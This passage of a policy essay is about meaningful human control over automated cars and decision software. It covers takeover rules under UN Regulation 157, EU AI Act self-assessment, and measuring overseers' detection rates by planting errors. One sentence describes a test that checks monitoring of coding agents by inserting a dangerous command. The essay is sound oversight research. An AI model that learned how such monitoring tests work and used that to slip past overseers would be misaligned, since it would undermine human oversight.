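Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the theory into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has explicit limits on where it may operate, and these are moral as well as technical.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
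- Each action of the machine can be linked to decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them.

The property most relevant to takeovers is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which includes having enough time. If a car alerts its driver only at the last second, or a manager signs off on hiring recommendations without taking part in the assessment, the person has full authority but very little ability. By this standard, the duty under German law to take over when a fault is obvious is hard to justify for a driver absorbed in reading.

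*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports a similar view from a workshop of 11 experts from industry, government and research. The participants thought that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 was often not meaningful, and that expecting a Level 3 driver to step in was unrealistic and potentially dangerous. However, the paper says Level 3 drivers must stay vigilant at all times, which Regulation 157 does not require, so the criticism is more convincing for Level 2. The workshop findings are also opinions, which the takeover experiments support only in part.

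### Should somebody still be able to stop the machine?

The theory challenges takeover rules because it implies that a driver with a working override may not be in control. It also implies that engineers and regulators may control a driverless car that nobody can stop at that moment, because they decided in advance how it would behave, understood its limits and accepted responsibility. A legislator who agreed could abolish the role of fallback user and concentrate on design and approval. Britain has gone part of the way by requiring the user-in-charge to act only after a takeover demand.

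In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell argue that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control does not require a person to be close to the event in space or time. But they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to control them in advance.

A more modest version of the objection seems right for civilian systems. People in the car, or whose benefits the software is about to cut off, should be able to halt the system even if its designers did their job well. Designers can't foresee everything. The people affected have the most to lose, and usually had no say in how the designers weighed the risks. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves want a reasonable way to overrule the machine.

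A person may have the authority to intervene without the ability to do it safely. A passenger who grabs the wheel at 95 km/h could cause a crash. Pressing a button that makes the car find a safe place to stop takes much less skill, and German law gives passengers in driverless vehicles this option without any duty to use it. This is sensible because a duty would make passengers responsible for dangers they failed to notice. For a benefits claimant, the equivalent would be an appeal that suspends the decision before the payments stop.

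### What the authority tests before approval

An authority that approves a car under UN Regulation 157 mostly examines the car itself. Under Annex 4, it audits the manufacturer's documents, which must explain how the car hands control to the driver and how the manufacturer arrived at its criteria for an available driver. The authority then makes spot checks, which include simulating a fault in at least one component.

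The manufacturer must also show that the system will not increase overall risk compared with manual driving. A strict authority could use this requirement to demand evidence of how ordinary people take over. But the annex mentions "testing with real end users" only as one example of a suitable test, so a company could presumably get approval without it. The annex requires auditors to be competent in two engineering safety standards but does not mention any qualification in psychology or human factors.

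Annex 5 covers tests on a closed track. The authority carries out or witnesses a minimum set of tests, such as stopping for a stationary motorcycle or reacting to a car that cuts in. It also verifies that the transition demand begins and escalates as it should, that the car checks whether the driver is available and attentive, and that the car stops automatically if nobody responds.

The criteria for passing come "solely from the technical requirements" of the regulation, so a car can pass if it gives the right warnings and detects the right signs, no matter how badly the person drives afterwards. The criteria also do not require that person to have been reading or to be new to the system.

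Tests on public roads follow under Annex 6 and must include overriding the system with the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake. The annex only recommends driving through a work zone, so the authority may approve a car without having seen it drive through one on a public road.

These tests show that the controls work, which is good evidence of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. They provide very little evidence about whether drivers understand the situation when they use the controls.

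### What the recorder leaves out

Once the car is on the road, its data recorder logs when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover demand, or starts an emergency manoeuvre or an automatic stop. It also logs severe failures, detected collisions and any suppression of the driver's input. In the roadworks example, the log might show a takeover demand at 14:05:10 and the driver switching the system off by steering at 14:05:13.

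Unlike the German Act, Regulation 157 requires a record of the reason for a takeover demand, but that reason may be no more specific than "unplanned event".

Each time may also be off by up to a second in either direction, so the apparent three seconds in the example could be anything from one to five. One second suggests the driver grabbed the wheel in surprise, while five would have left time to check the mirrors. The required entries do not include where the driver was looking, what they had been doing, or how steadily they drove afterwards.

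After a crash, investigators can retrieve the entries from the previous 30 seconds together with the car's crash data. This helps establish who was driving, but a driver who swerves and avoids a crash leaves no record of the near miss.

Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones, but the monitoring duty refers to incidents "caused by the engaged automated lane keeping system". If a driver steers into a closed lane five seconds after a handover and crashes, the system is already off. The manufacturer could argue that the duty doesn't cover this crash, even if the handover caused it.

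### When the provider checks its own system

For most high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment and decisions on benefits, Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers carry out their own conformity assessments. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires.

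Outside bodies have a larger role in assessing biometric systems and products such as medical devices. A provider of a biometric system must use an outside body if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or if no such standards exist. For products such as medical devices, the laws that govern them often require an outside assessment.

Self-assessment has some value, because the provider knows the product best, and authorities can demand the documents and penalise false claims. But a provider can show that its override button works without measuring whether recruiters use it on the right applicants. The standard that might include a way to test this is still a draft.

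The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified a match. An authority can therefore tell from the log that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second person looked at the photograph.

### Two overseers with the same override rate

To check whether its overseers are effective, an employer may start by counting how often they overrule the software. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Two overseers each review all 1,000 and override 20.

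| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 2 | 16 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 18 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 80% |
| Errors left after the review | 36 | 8 |

A and B override at the same rate, but B removes more than half of the errors and A nearly doubles them. A still does better than chance, since overriding 20 recommendations at random would catch 0.4 errors on average. But A's overrides are not accurate enough to improve on a system that is right 98% of the time.

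Nozick's idea explains why the override rate is so uninformative. An overseer tracks the quality of the recommendations only if they would reject a wrong one and accept a right one. The detection rate measures how often they reject wrong ones, and the share of correct recommendations overturned (1.8% for A and 0.4% for B) measures how often they reject right ones.

### Planting errors

To calculate a detection rate, the employer must know which outputs are wrong. Experts could check all 1,000 again, but at three minutes each this would take 50 hours to find 20 errors. Planting known errors among the outputs takes less time, as an overseer would need five hours to review 100 of them.

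Airports have long tested luggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. Anthropic's test used the same principle for coding agents, replacing one command in each session with a dangerous one.

A handful of planted errors is too few to judge an individual overseer. If an overseer catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%.

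A refusal planted to test overseers must never reach a real claimant, so the software has to withdraw it automatically after the review. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep overseers more alert. The test would then overstate how well they normally catch errors, though the added alertness could also be a reason to keep planting errors permanently. If the planted errors are too crude, overseers may learn to recognise them and still miss the real mistakes.

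In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied drivers' control over partially automated cars in a simulator. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the 24 drivers had to prevent the crash. Afterwards they rated how much control they had felt and how well the car had understood their intentions. The more the driver and the system had steered against each other, the less the driver tended to feel understood.

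The experiment shows how to compare drivers' impressions with what they did. But the researchers had told the drivers that the system might fail, and it failed in every automated trial, so the results can't show how often an unsuspecting driver would notice a failure. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. Overconfident drivers may also report feeling in control when they are not.

### Rehearsing a takeover

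Drivers who expect a transition demand are better prepared than those who have been reading for half an hour. A realistic trial therefore has to surprise its participants, which fully works only once per person.

This makes such trials time-consuming, especially if the rule concerns the slowest drivers rather than the average. To be 95% confident that fewer than one driver in 100 fails, a manufacturer would have to surprise about 300 drivers without a failure. At 90 minutes each, the length of George and colleagues' sessions, that would take 450 hours, which a carmaker could manage. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 fails, it would need about 3,000 drivers and 4,500 hours, or more than two years of 40-hour weeks on one simulator.

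A trial of this kind should also count drivers as failing if they never respond or if they take the wheel without looking at the lane they steer into. The sample must include older, tired and inexperienced drivers. George and colleagues' participants were aged between 23 and 36, and a narrow age range is a common limitation of studies that recruit at a university.

Cars in everyday use could provide more data by occasionally prompting the driver, on a quiet stretch of road, to look up and hold the wheel while the system keeps driving. The prompt would have to differ from an ordinary transition demand, which must end in a takeover or a stop. If these prompts were frequent, they might teach drivers that the signal is rarely urgent.

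The experts in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop wanted drivers to be assessed regularly and to train more in simulators, as airline pilots do. They also wanted authorities to reassess cars after software updates. An update can change when a car signals the driver to take over, after its owner has become used to the old behaviour.

### Workload limits and failed takeovers

Planted errors can also help an employer set a workload limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overseer catches 80% of errors when reviewing 20 files an hour and 40% at 60 an hour. For 1,000 files with 20 errors, the slower pace takes 50 hours and misses 4 errors, while the faster pace takes about 17 hours and misses 12. The slower pace therefore requires about four extra hours of work for each additional error caught. Those hours are worth paying for if an error would leave a family without an income, but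 perhaps not if it would put an email in the wrong folder.

EU law already limits how long lorry drivers may drive without a break, normally to four and a half hours, and a device in the cab records their driving time. A limit on how many files a reviewer may handle per hour would be just as easy to record but harder to make effective, because software can measure how long a file stays open but not whether anybody is reading it.

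Reporting failed takeovers would cost manufacturers less than most of these tests, since the recorder already logs each demand and each automatic stop. Access to the data depends on national law, but an authority would need only totals, without names or locations. The main risk is choosing the wrong total. Suppose two models each issue 10,000 transition demands:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
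| Automatic stops because nobody took over | 200 | 50 |
| Crashes or emergency braking within 30 seconds of a takeover | 5 | 40 |

The authority needs to count both automatic stops and takeovers by drivers who are not ready. Model B would look four times as good on automatic stops alone, but it may stop less often because it accepts any tug at the wheel as a takeover, which lets more drivers take control before they are ready. Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to report critical incidents, but not the total number of automatic stops or of premature takeovers.
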